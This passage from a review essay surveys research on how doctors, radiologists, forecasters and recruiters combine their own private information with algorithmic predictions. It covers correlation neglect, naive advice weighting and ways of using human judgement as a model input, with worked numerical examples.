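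When doctors tested patients whom the model rated as low-risk, the results usually didn't justify their suspicion. Only 1% of the lowest-risk tenth of tested patients went on to have treatment, compared with 55% of the highest-risk tenth. Testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained in the lowest-risk fifth and about $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. If hospitals should pay at most $150,000 per year of life gained, 62% of the tests were not worth doing. Doctors might have ordered some of these tests knowing that the risk was low, because the hospital earned money from them, but this motive can't explain why they also left many high-risk patients untested.

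Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the model's highest-risk group. Taken at face value, the model's predictions meant that testing the rest of the high-risk patients would find 2,738 more blockages, about ten times as many as the doctors had found in the same part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible and looked for information that the doctors had and the model lacked. They found it in patients' ECGs, which the doctors had seen and used well. ECGs were available for some patients, and adding them lowered the predicted risk of every highest-risk untested patient who had one.

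Private information did not explain all of the missing tests, though. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when a patient has at least a 2% chance of having a serious heart problem or dying within 30 days. Among untested patients, 1.1% had such an event, but the rate was 8.3% in the two highest-risk groups, which contained about 0.9% of the untested. Patients in these groups were in less danger than the model had predicted, but in enough danger to justify considering a test.

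A doctor might also have recognised the danger but thought the patient too frail for a stent. The researchers excluded patients with known reasons to avoid treatment, but doctors could have noticed other reasons. Even so, a doctor who suspected a heart problem would normally order an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps in choosing drugs. Among the highest-risk patients who had neither a heart test nor an ECG, 4.3% had a serious event within 30 days. Most of these patients' doctors had probably not suspected a heart problem.

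As a further check, the researchers compared patients who arrived on different shifts. Some triage teams send more patients for testing than others, and which team a patient meets depends largely on when they arrive. More testing made no detectable difference to patients on average. But for the highest-risk patients, arriving on a high-testing shift rather than a low-testing one reduced deaths over the following year by about 2.6 percentage points, or roughly a third.

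That effect is surprisingly large. The paper estimates that on a Monday evening, doctors tested 19.9% of these patients on the highest-testing shifts and 16.8% on the lowest-testing shifts. If this difference is typical, nearly every additional test would have had to save a life to produce the effect. The difference between shifts is larger in a second estimate, which makes the result more plausible, but staff on high-testing shifts may also have given heart patients better care in other ways. The 30-day outcomes are stronger evidence that doctors missed people who needed testing.

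Mullainathan and Obermeyer found both kinds of error again in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Those records had no ECGs, so the researchers could not check as carefully for private information.

### Two verdicts on the same guideline

Studies of treatment also have to account for harm. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents about two-thirds of these strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. Since 2006, guidelines have recommended using a checklist called CHADS2 to decide whom to treat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke.

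Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied nearly 5,800 doctors and 113,000 patients in the American veterans' health system between 2002 and 2013. They searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the checklist, to separate doctors who didn't know about it from those who knew and disagreed. Even doctors who knew about the checklist departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

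To judge those departures, the researchers used data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much warfarin would reduce each patient's risk of stroke. They concluded that the doctors chose patients about as well as a random rule would have. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores would have prevented 14% more strokes for each bleed caused. A rule that used everything the researchers had learned from the trials would have prevented 22% more.

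The trials had not shown clearly whether warfarin causes more bleeding in some patients than in others, and the calculation in effect treated this harm as unrelated to the benefit. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the same patients without that assumption and largely reversed their conclusion (*Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, conference slides). They found that the patients with the most to gain from warfarin also tend to have the highest risk of bleeding without it.

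Suppose warfarin lowers one patient's chance of a stroke by 6 percentage points and another's by 3, and that a bleed is as bad as a stroke. If the drug raises each patient's chance of a bleed by 2 points, the net benefit is 4 points for the first patient and 1 for the second. If it raises the chance of a bleed by 5 points for the first patient and 1 for the second, the net benefit is 1 point for the first and 2 for the second. A doctor who treats only the second patient seems to be making a mistake if the added bleeding risk is the same for both patients, but is right if it differs in this way.

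In the 2025 analysis, no doctor did better than CHADS2 if the harm from bleeding is unrelated to the benefit of treatment. If the harm rises in proportion to a patient's existing risk of bleeding, more than 90% of doctors did better, and following the guideline could be worse than treating patients at random.

The trials are not enough to show which assumption is right. Comparing results across trials is too imprecise to help much. Within the trials, patients with a higher predicted risk bled more when they took warfarin, which supports the doctors. But the same prediction failed among patients who didn't take the drug, so it may not measure underlying risk very well.

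Even if the doctors were right, they may not have seen anything that was missing from the records. Abaluck and colleagues estimated bleeding risk from recorded facts, and a better guideline could use those facts too. It is also unclear how much the doctors considered bleeding risk. The 2022 paper reports that adding measures of bleeding and fall risk did little to explain who received treatment, whereas the 2025 slides report that doctors generally responded to bleeding risk.

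### Giving the middle cases to the doctor

Danish research on urinary infections comes closer to showing which decisions should stay with doctors. A laboratory takes about three days to test a urine sample for bacteria, so a family doctor must decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic immediately or wait. The result shows whether the patient had an infection, whichever choice the doctor made. This avoids the selective labels problem, at least for patients whose doctors sent a sample.

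Ribers and Ullrich, in *Machine learning and physician prescribing*, used laboratory results from 2010 to 2012 to predict infection in 48,406 first consultations. Their model drew on earlier prescriptions and tests, age, employment, income and many other recorded facts. Given one infected and one uninfected patient, it gave the infected one the higher risk 72% of the time. It had no data on the patient's symptoms or the results of quick tests done during the visit.

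The researchers then simulated a policy with two cut-offs. Patients with a low predicted risk would wait for the laboratory result, those with a high predicted risk would get an antibiotic immediately, and the doctor would decide about everyone in between. The model would make 47% of the decisions. Total prescriptions would fall by 8.1%, and prescriptions to people without a bacterial infection would fall by 20.3%, while the number of infected patients treated at the first visit would not fall. Only rules that combined the model with the doctors improved on the doctors' existing decisions.

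Compared with the model, the doctors did best when the predicted risk was in the middle of the range, and they did worse than the model at both ends. This may be because the same test result changes a middling risk more than a very low or very high one. Suppose a quick urine test multiplies the odds of infection by four if it is positive and divides them by four if it is negative. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 80% or 20%, which is a good reason to treat after a positive result and not after a negative one. A predicted risk of 5% becomes only 17% or 1%. A doctor who prescribes whenever the test is positive will make good decisions about patients at 50% but write mostly needless prescriptions for patients at 5%.

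The doctors' advantage was also largest where they used quick tests most, so their private information may have come largely from a urine test rather than from an impression of the patient. If so, a model that received the test results might need the doctor's input less often.

The gains come from a simulation that assumes doctors would follow the policy and decide the middle cases as well as before. Some people with infections would have to wait for treatment, and some without infections would get antibiotics immediately. When Ribers and Ullrich stopped the policy from shifting prescriptions between social groups, total prescriptions fell by between 6.1% and 8.1%, depending on the group. They found that the cut-offs would need adjusting over time.

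Some of what the study counts as overprescribing may reflect doctors' priorities. Ullrich and Ribers found in *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill* that family doctors differ in how well they diagnose infections and in how they weigh curing a patient against the wider harm of antibiotic resistance.

### Why extra knowledge doesn't guarantee better decisions

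Doctors can have information that a risk model lacks and still overlook much of the information it uses. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared statistical models that used increasing numbers of recorded facts. The model that best predicted which patients doctors would test for a heart attack used 49 facts, while the model that best predicted the results of those tests used 224. The doctors weighed most of the 49 facts reasonably well, though they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Most of the other facts matter only slightly by themselves, and anyone would find it hard to add them up during an emergency visit.

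A doctor who overlooks recorded facts can also miss private information. An ECG may reveal a danger that isn't in the records, but a doctor who doesn't suspect a heart problem has little reason to order one. Doctors may therefore have the least private information about the patients whose risk they have underestimated.

The Danish doctors seem to have had a different problem, since Ribers and Ullrich found no sign that the doctors' prescribing followed a simpler model than the one needed to predict infection. The doctors may have done poorly at the ends of the risk range because they gave quick tests too much weight when the records already made the answer fairly clear, or because they were more willing to prescribe than Ribers and Ullrich were.

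Doctors may also notice something important and not act on it. In the Flemish study, doctors did not refer nine of the 21 children with serious infections at the first visit, although they had had a gut feeling about four of them. The emergency doctors treating bleeding patients did the opposite and admitted almost everyone. This caution protected patients, but it meant that what the doctors noticed about a particular patient seldom changed the decision.

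## Why do people with useful information still combine it badly with a prediction?

An ideal decision-maker who has information the model lacks can only gain from also seeing the model's prediction, but real judges and doctors often don't. Researchers can rarely tell why from court and hospital records, because nobody knows what the same person would have decided about the same case without the prediction. Experimenters can find out by controlling who sees the prediction and who gets the private information.

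### Chest X-rays with and without help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. One of the trials ran from January to May 2022, according to its public registry entry, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023).

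The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability of each condition from the image alone. The private information was the patient's clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. History matters because a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is likely if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one.

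Each radiologist assessed patients in four ways: with the X-ray alone, with the history added, with the AI's prediction added, and with both. Some radiologists read the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how a prediction changed a radiologist's assessment of the same patient. Because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared each answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history.

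The history made the radiologists more accurate, reducing the average gap between their stated probabilities and the specialists' verdict by 4%. Part of that gain may have arisen because the specialists had read the same history, but it still suggests that the radiologists could use private information.

The AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was closer to the specialists' assessments than 78% of the radiologists were. Seeing a prediction moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to it. The predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability, but made the radiologists less accurate when they gave an intermediate one. The radiologists also did worse with the AI in cases where they had been confident without it that the condition was absent.

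### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. They also showed a form of correlation neglect, treating the prediction as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray.

The researchers measured both errors with an equation for how a radiologist's odds change:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

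The likelihood ratio is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. For an ideal decision-maker, b and d would both equal one, and they would count only what the AI's prediction adds to their own reading. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The equation fitted the data much better when they assumed that radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading than when they assumed that radiologists allowed for it.

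Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on a patient's X-ray and estimates a 50% chance that the patient has it. The AI assesses the same shadow more accurately, and nobody has any other information about the patient. The best estimate is then the AI's prediction.

| AI's prediction | Best estimate | Radiologist who treats the AI as independent | Same radiologist, but with b = 0.26 |
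|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 16% | 39% |
| 30% | 30% | 79% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 64% |

In the last row, the radiologist wrongly takes the AI's agreement as confirmation. The shadow has already raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, and counting it again raises them to 9:1. In the middle row, the radiologist has already allowed for the shadow, so a prediction of only 30% from the more accurate AI is a reason to lower their estimate. They raise it instead, because 30% is three times the usual rate and looks like further evidence of the condition.

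These invented numbers reproduce the pattern in the experiment. A confident "no" from the AI moves the radiologist's estimate the right way but not far enough, while a middling prediction makes it worse. Giving the AI little weight loses most of the benefit in the first row but limits the damage from the other error in the other two rows. A hospital that told its radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore improve some readings and make others worse.

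In about a quarter of the real readings, the equation implied that a radiologist who ignored the overlap would move in the right direction without overshooting. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average gap from the specialists' verdict by 0.095. The gap grew by 0.042 in the 22.5% of readings where the equation implied a move in the wrong direction, and by 0.032 in the remaining half, where the radiologist might overshoot. These gains and losses almost cancel out, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference on average.

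The equation only summarises behaviour, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. It also assumes that the probabilities a radiologist gave without the AI capture everything in their reading that overlaps with the AI's. Open distrust doesn't seem to explain the low weight, since only 16% of the participants said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis by Yu and colleagues in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve. They also cite one by Martin in which people who judged their own accuracy well gained more.

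Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should read each X-ray. For one common condition, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists should read only about half of the cases, mostly without the AI. This division makes sense only as long as radiologists make the two errors, because an ideal radiologist would want to see the prediction in every case they read.

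### How much overlap is too much?

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* offers a general way to think about these results. It splits the effect of AI help into two parts:

gain from AI help = value of the AI's information − loss from misusing it.

The value of the AI's information is what an ideal decision-maker with the person's knowledge would gain by also seeing the prediction. If error is measured as squared distance from the truth, the loss from misusing the prediction is the average squared distance between the ideal estimate and the person's actual estimate. If this loss is greater than the value, the person would do better without the AI.

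The framework's next case is a person whose only fault is correlation neglect. The person and the AI each average a set of equally informative clues, and overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The table applies the framework's formulas to an overlap of 60%, with errors scaled so that someone with no clues would have an average squared error of 1.

| AI's clues compared with the person's | Person alone | Person with AI, ideal use | Person with AI, correlation neglect | AI alone |
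|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as many | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.833 |
| Four fifths as many | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.480 | 0.556 |
| One and a half times as many | 0.500 | 0.397 | 0.433 | 0.400 |

The weak AI makes the person's estimate slightly worse because it adds few new clues and the person counts the shared ones twice. The middling AI adds enough new clues to make up for this, and the pair does better than either would alone. With the strong AI, the person does better than they would unaided, but worse than the AI would alone.

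When overlap is below one half, a person with correlation neglect always gains from seeing the AI's prediction. Above one half, seeing the prediction makes them do worse unless the AI is strong enough. If overlap is high enough (above three quarters in this example), the person and AI together are never the best choice, however strong the AI is. Overlap stays roughly constant as an AI gets better at using the same kind of data, so a more accurate X-ray classifier would still share most of its evidence with the radiologist. Giving it a new kind of data could change the overlap.

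The framework also implies that if AI keeps improving and people keep double-counting, the AI alone will eventually do best. That conclusion depends on the double-counting, since in every row of the table a person who combines both sources ideally has the smallest error. The person in this model gives the AI's clues full weight, whereas the radiologists gave them much less. Someone who underweighted the AI would lose less from double-counting and gain less from the new clues.

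### Averaging with the algorithm

People also misjudge how much to move when they know something that the algorithm doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit they call naive advice weighting. The person makes a forecast, looks at the algorithm's, and settles on a weighted average:

final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast.

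The mistake is to use the same w every time, whether or not the person has valuable private information.

Suppose a planner forecasts a product's weekly sales and averages that forecast with an algorithm's. The algorithm predicts better from the sales history, and the planner's forecasts are usually 20 units too high. One week, the planner also knows about a promotion that will add 100 units and isn't in the algorithm's data.

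| | Algorithm | Planner's own forecast | Average | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 |
| Week with the promotion | 100 | 220 | 160 | 200 |

The planner moves 10 units away from the algorithm in the ordinary week, when there was no reason to move, and only 60 in the week of the promotion, when the right move was 100. No constant weight would be right in both weeks, because the planner's own forecast should get no weight in the first and five sixths of the weight in the second.

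The planner could instead start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for what the planner alone knows. This change, known as a private information adjustment, is zero in the first week and 100 in the second. Adjusting the forecast this way also keeps the planner's weaker reading of the sales history out of the final number.

In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants an algorithm's predictions and asked them to forecast demand for 20 products. Participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight each time, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them. Participants became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm, and their error fell by 25%. In a third, the researchers steered participants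 away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to move from the algorithm's prediction, which cut the error by 34%.

A list of inputs might also help the child-welfare workers described earlier, who often didn't know what the model had taken into account. But screening a family is harder than forecasting 20 products online. A worker may know that the model uses past reports and still be unsure how much of a caller's story those reports already reflect.

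Constant weighting might also explain why small adjustments so often made forecasts worse at the companies Fildes and colleagues studied. A planner who averages their own forecast with the computer's will change the computer's number whenever the two differ, even when the planner has no private information. The radiologists' behaviour also fits constant weighting. Radiologists who have read a patient's history have more private information and should usually rely less on the AI, but they moved toward its predictions by about the same amount with or without the history. This is only indirect evidence, because a patient's history can also support the AI's prediction.

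People sometimes give private information too much weight instead, as the bail judges did when they overreacted to another defendant's shocking crime.

### When nobody knows how good the model is

Before they began, the radiologists had seen the results of earlier tests of the AI and 50 sample predictions. Many people have to use a model without this information, which can make it hard for even a perfectly rational person to benefit. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, give the example of a scientist who wants help choosing experiments. The scientist can easily ask a language model to forecast hundreds of results and compare its forecasts with their own, but has to run the experiments to find out how accurate the model is.

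Byun and Wilder ask when such a person can find a way of using the AI that sometimes reduces their expected error and never increases it, however accurate the AI is within the range they consider possible. This depends on whether the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, or if the AI tends to be too high when the person is too low, such a method exists as long as the AI's forecasts have a certain minimum relationship with the truth.

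The method is to respond only to the surprising part of the AI's forecast. Suppose a scientist predicts an effect of 10 and knows that the AI usually forecasts 12 in such cases. If it forecasts 16 this time, the surprise is 4, and the scientist raises their own prediction by a small fraction of that, perhaps to 11. The fraction has to be small enough to be safe even if the AI's forecasts are as poor as the scientist fears.

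If the two tend to make the same mistakes, a safe method exists only when

c < m × n,

where c is the highest plausible covariance between their errors (a measure of how far they err together), m is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's own forecasts that is noise. If m is 0.4 and half of the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, c must be below 0.2. For an expert whose forecasts are only 10% noise, the limit falls to 0.04. The better the expert, the harder it is to be sure that using the AI will help.

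Byun and Wilder found that people's errors on forecasting and social-science questions were positively correlated with those of language models. Asking the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. This correlation gives people a good reason to be cautious with an unfamiliar model, and some apparent stubbornness may be caution of this kind. It justifies the radiologists' behaviour less well, because they knew how the AI had performed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

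### Recruiters who stopped looking

People usually have to gather private information before they can combine it with a prediction, by asking a question, reading a file or examining a patient. A good prediction can make this seem unnecessary. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a more accurate AI can therefore produce a less accurate human-AI team.

To simplify the argument, suppose a careful check of a job application always gives the right answer, but the effort bothers a recruiter as much as a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 85% of the time, checking removes a 15% risk, so the recruiter checks everything and is always right. If the AI is right 92% of the time, the risk is only 8%, so the recruiter accepts every recommendation and is right 92% of the time. The recruiter behaves sensibly in both cases, but the employer gets worse decisions with the better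 AI.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software job. Their only task was to judge whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an application, and Dell'Acqua measured their effort by their clicks and the time they spent.

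Recruiters were randomly assigned an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those given an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it on eight applications. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time and effort on the applications and were less likely to accept its recommendations automatically. They also made more accurate decisions than those with the 85% AI.

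Inattention may not be the whole explanation. A recruiter who always followed the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time. So unless the recruiters with the weaker AI were right more often than that, those with the better one must have lost accuracy by rejecting good advice. Experienced recruiters, who accounted for most of the difference between the groups, improved on the weaker AI. But they did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was always right and any mistake had to come from overriding it.

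The experiment is also better evidence about effort than about private information. The developers built the 75% and 85% algorithms from the same survey that supplied the applications, so the algorithms may already have used much of what a recruiter uncovered by clicking. According to a later summary from Harvard, people with a reliable tool may stop gathering their own information. That would do the most harm in places like a child-welfare hotline, where the model can't supply what a screener fails to ask the caller.

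### Two scores for the same applicant

University admissions officers showed little sign of deferring to a model in a field experiment. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Beside each application, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. The researchers built two models with the same inputs and similar accuracy but trained them on slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and the researchers randomised which model's score the officers saw.

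On average, applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable of the two models' scores, even when the scores were far apart. Arbitrary differences in how the models were trained therefore had little effect on who got in. The officers saw only one score and had no indication that another model disagreed, so the experiment doesn't show whether displaying a model's uncertainty would change experts' judgements.

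The officers could have produced this result either by weighing the score sensibly against everything else they knew or by hardly looking at it. Lee and colleagues favour the first explanation. The university had offered the score only as a rough guide to which applications to read early or more carefully, and there was no objectively correct decision to compare the officers' choices with.

The officers may have lost little by ignoring the score. The models used material from the application to imitate the university's past decisions. The officers read that application themselves, along with essays and recommendation letters that the models didn't capture, so a careful reader could learn little new from the score.

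## Can a person's judgement be used as an input to the model?

A hospital can use a doctor's private information without letting the doctor overrule the model. It can record the doctor's judgement as another input and fit a model to past cases to find out how much weight to give it. The doctor then doesn't have to combine private information with the model's prediction, which the radiologists and forecasters in the last section did badly.

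Doctors already use a score that includes their own judgement. The Wells score helps them decide whether a patient may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. It gives 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg, 1.5 points each for a pulse above 100, recent surgery or immobility, and an earlier clot, and 1 point each for cancer and coughing up blood. It adds 3 points if the doctor thinks that no other diagnosis is more likely. In a common version, patients with more than 4 points have a scan, and the others first have a blood test that can rule out a clot.

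Suppose a patient has a pulse of 110 and had an operation two weeks ago. That makes 3 points, so the patient has the blood test. If the doctor also thinks a clot is the most likely explanation, the total is 6 and the patient has a scan. But if the patient has no other points, the doctor's opinion gives a total of only 3. The opinion counts for as much as any other item, but unlike an override, it isn't enough on its own to lead to a scan.

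The doctor's opinion probably depends partly on the pulse and the operation, which already earn points separately. The designers of the score accounted for this overlap by fitting all the items together in a regression on past patients, so the weight on the judgement reflects what it adds to the other items. But that weight is an average, so a suspected clot adds the same 3 points whether the doctor is usually right or suspects one in every breathless patient.

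### Poor forecasters can still be useful

A person's forecast can improve a model even if it is no more accurate than the model's own. *Is Expert Input Valuable?* (2019), by Rouba Ibrahim and Song-Hee Kim, used one hospital's data to predict how long operations would take. Models that combined physicians' forecasts with the data did better than models that used either alone.

A model can easily correct a person's forecasts when they are wrong by a consistent amount. In a study of 17,246 procedures at three hospitals, Kwong, Noorchenarboo and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Predict How Long a Surgery Will Take*, found that surgeons' estimates were more than 18 minutes too short on average. A model that receives those estimates can learn to add 18 minutes. But if a surgeon's estimate is 40 minutes too low one day and 4 minutes too high the next for no particular reason, the model has no pattern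 to learn and can only give the surgeon's estimates less weight, which also discards some of what the surgeon knows.

### Asking for the adjustment instead of the forecast

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), Ibrahim, Kim and Jordan Tong reduce this loss by asking people only for the private information adjustment described in the last section. The algorithm then determines how much of the adjustment to use, whereas people in the last section applied it themselves to make their final forecasts.

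Suppose an algorithm predicts from the records that an operation will take 120 minutes. The surgeon has examined the patient and correctly expects scar tissue, which isn't in the records, to add 15 minutes. If the hospital asks for a full forecast, the surgeon also has to estimate the other 120 minutes from the records, and might be 10 minutes too low one day and 10 minutes too high another, giving a forecast of 125 or 145. An algorithm that receives 145 can't determine how much of the extra 25 minutes comes from scar tissue and how much from misreading the records. If the hospital asks only how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction, the surgeon doesn't have to estimate anything from the records and answers 15.

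A simple version of the argument uses three quantities. V is the effect of the private information on the operation's length, e is the surgeon's random error in reading the records, and f is the random error in judging the private information. All three average zero and are unrelated to one another. The surgeon's full forecast differs from the algorithm's by V + e + f, while the reported adjustment is V + f. In both cases the algorithm multiplies the difference by a weight and adds the result to its own forecast. The best weight is

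weight = variance of V / variance of the reported difference,

and the average squared error that remains is the variance of V × (1 − weight). If V and e each have a variance of 100 and f has a variance of 25, the results are:

| What the surgeon reports | Weight | Average squared error | Prediction for the patient with scar tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 120 |
| Full forecast | 0.44 | 56 | 122 or 131 |
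| Adjustment | 0.80 | 20 | 132 |

The operation actually takes 135 minutes. The adjustment gets the algorithm closest because the algorithm can trust it more.

Asking people for an adjustment instead of a full forecast helps only because people are inconsistent. If a surgeon always adds 10 minutes too many for patients over 70, the algorithm can learn that error and subtract it, so a full forecast would be just as useful. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the two questions work equally well for a perfectly consistent forecaster. The advantage of the adjustment grows with people's random error in using public information and shrinks with their random error in using private information. In the example, raising the variance of f from 25 to 400 gives average squared errors of 83 and 80, so the choice of question hardly matters.

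Experiments with students and with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, supported these predictions. But the method depends on people knowing which facts the model has already counted, and child-welfare workers often didn't know this. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, lists such double counting among the causes of harmful adjustments, along with optimism and political interference. It also describes laboratory studies in which people made better adjustments after seeing a database of outcomes from similar past situations or, if the underlying pattern was simple, the reasoning behind a statistical forecast.

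Fitting the weight to past sales gives some protection against double counting. If planners' adjustments have mostly repeated what the forecast already included, the weight will be small. But a small weight also shrinks the occasional adjustment based on new information.

All of this requires a record of past judgements and outcomes. Byun and Wilder wrote instructions for language models that are meant to work without one. The model receives a summary of people's forecasts, estimates how wrong they are likely to be, and corrects by twice that amount. If people forecast 40% and the model estimates that this is 10 points too low, it answers 60%, so the average of the two forecasts is 50%. This works only if the model correctly estimates the direction of people's errors. If it gets the direction wrong, the average is worse than the original forecast.

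### Listening only where it has helped

Using a single weight also means treating the doctor's judgement as equally informative about every patient. In their indistinguishability framework, Alur and colleagues instead identify groups of patients that the model can't tell apart and test whether the doctor can.

The simplest groups would contain patients with identical records, but there are too many possible records. Among 2,893 of the patients in the bleeding study described earlier, the nine inputs to the risk score formed 669 different combinations, most of them shared by only a handful of people. Alur and colleagues therefore begin by choosing a class of models that the hospital could realistically use, such as the three-question decision trees mentioned earlier. They call a group of patients indistinguishable if

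|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

within the group for every model f in the class, where α is a small number. In other words, none of these models' predictions has more than a very weak relationship with who falls ill. The method then has three steps:

1. Sort past patients into indistinguishable groups.
2. Within each group, fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the doctor's judgement.
3. For a new patient, find the right group and use its line.

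In a group where the doctor's judgement has nothing to do with the outcome, the line is flat and the prediction ignores the doctor.

Suppose one group contains 100 patients, 40 of whom fall ill. No model in the class can do much better than predicting a 40% risk for everyone, which has an average squared error of 0.24. The doctor is worried about 50 of the patients, and 32 of those fall ill, compared with 8 of the other 50. Predicting 64% for the first 50 and 16% for the rest lowers the error to 0.182.

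Alur and colleagues prove that the error in each group falls below that of any model in the class by at least

4 × Cov(Y, doctor's judgement)² − 2α.

In the example, the covariance is 0.32 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.12. Four times its square is 0.058, which equals the improvement from 0.24 to 0.182 when α is zero. With the same covariance, the improvement would be larger than this minimum if the doctor had worried about many fewer or many more than half of the patients.

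The guarantee applies when the hospital knows the true relationships within each group. In practice it has to estimate them, and a line fitted to a few dozen patients may slope the wrong way. The comparison is also limited to the chosen class of models. The method benefits whether the doctor has noticed something that isn't in the records or is just using the records in a way that a three-question tree can't copy. The doctor's judgement may therefore add less if the hospital later adopts a more flexible model.

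For the bleeding patients, adding the doctors' decisions improved the forecasts by no more than chance could explain. This may be partly because the doctors gave only a yes or a no, and nearly always said yes, so most of their answers added little information. The proof also covers richer inputs, such as written notes. A doctor who gave a probability might have helped more.

The same groups can show where a hospital doesn't need a doctor's judgement. In the test data, doctors had admitted every patient in the highest-risk group, those with a predicted risk of at least 90%. Admitting this group automatically, 7.6% of patients, would therefore not have changed the results, and it would protect such patients from a doctor's mistake in the future.

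### What the person was about to do

A person's intended choice can reveal something about a case even when they can't explain their judgement. Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl showed in 2015 how much this can matter, using an invented casino with two slot machines. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time on either machine, while those assigned a machine at random win 30% of the time on either.

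The difference arises because hidden factors, such as whether a gambler is drunk, affect both the choice of machine and the chance of winning. Suppose half of the gamblers prefer each machine. Random assignment gives half of the gamblers the machine they wanted, and those gamblers win 15% of the time. Since the average is 30%, the other half must win 45% of the time. The best policy is to ask gamblers which machine they want and send them to the other one. An experiment that ignored their preferences would make the machines look equally good and would not reveal this policy.

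If I is the action a person intends, the general rule is to choose the action a with the highest value of

E[outcome under action a | X, I].

An algorithm that tries out the machines but ignores intentions falls short of this policy at a constant rate, however long it plays. An algorithm that records results separately for each combination of intention and action can learn the policy.

The casino is an extreme case because the gamblers' instincts are always wrong. Doctors' intentions are more likely to be a mixture. Mats Stensrud, Julien Laurendeau and Aaron Sarvet proposed treatment rules that take the doctor's intention as an input and called them "superoptimal", because they can beat the best rule based on recorded facts alone. Here is an example with 250 patients in each row:

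| Patients | Doctor intends | Recover with surgery | Recover with a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Surgery | 80% | 60% |
| Younger | Drug | 50% | 60% |
| Older | Surgery | 50% | 60% |
| Older | Drug | 40% | 50% |

The doctors choose well for younger patients, perhaps because they notice who is too frail for an operation. But they operate on older patients who would do better with the drug. If the doctors decide, 600 of the 1,000 patients recover. The same number recover under a rule based only on age, which gives surgery to all the younger patients and the drug to all the older ones. A rule that uses both age and the doctors' intentions follows the doctors for younger patients and gives every older patient the drug, and 625 recover.

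Such a rule can never do worse than the doctors or the age-based rule if the recovery rates are known, because it can copy either of them. But the rates are hard to find. In ordinary records, patients receive the treatment their doctor intended, so nobody sees how the younger patients intended for the drug would have done with surgery. An ordinary randomised trial includes both treatments but usually doesn't record what the doctor would have chosen. Researchers can either ask doctors for their choice before randomising, or combine a trial with ordinary records from the same population and do the subtraction used for the casino.

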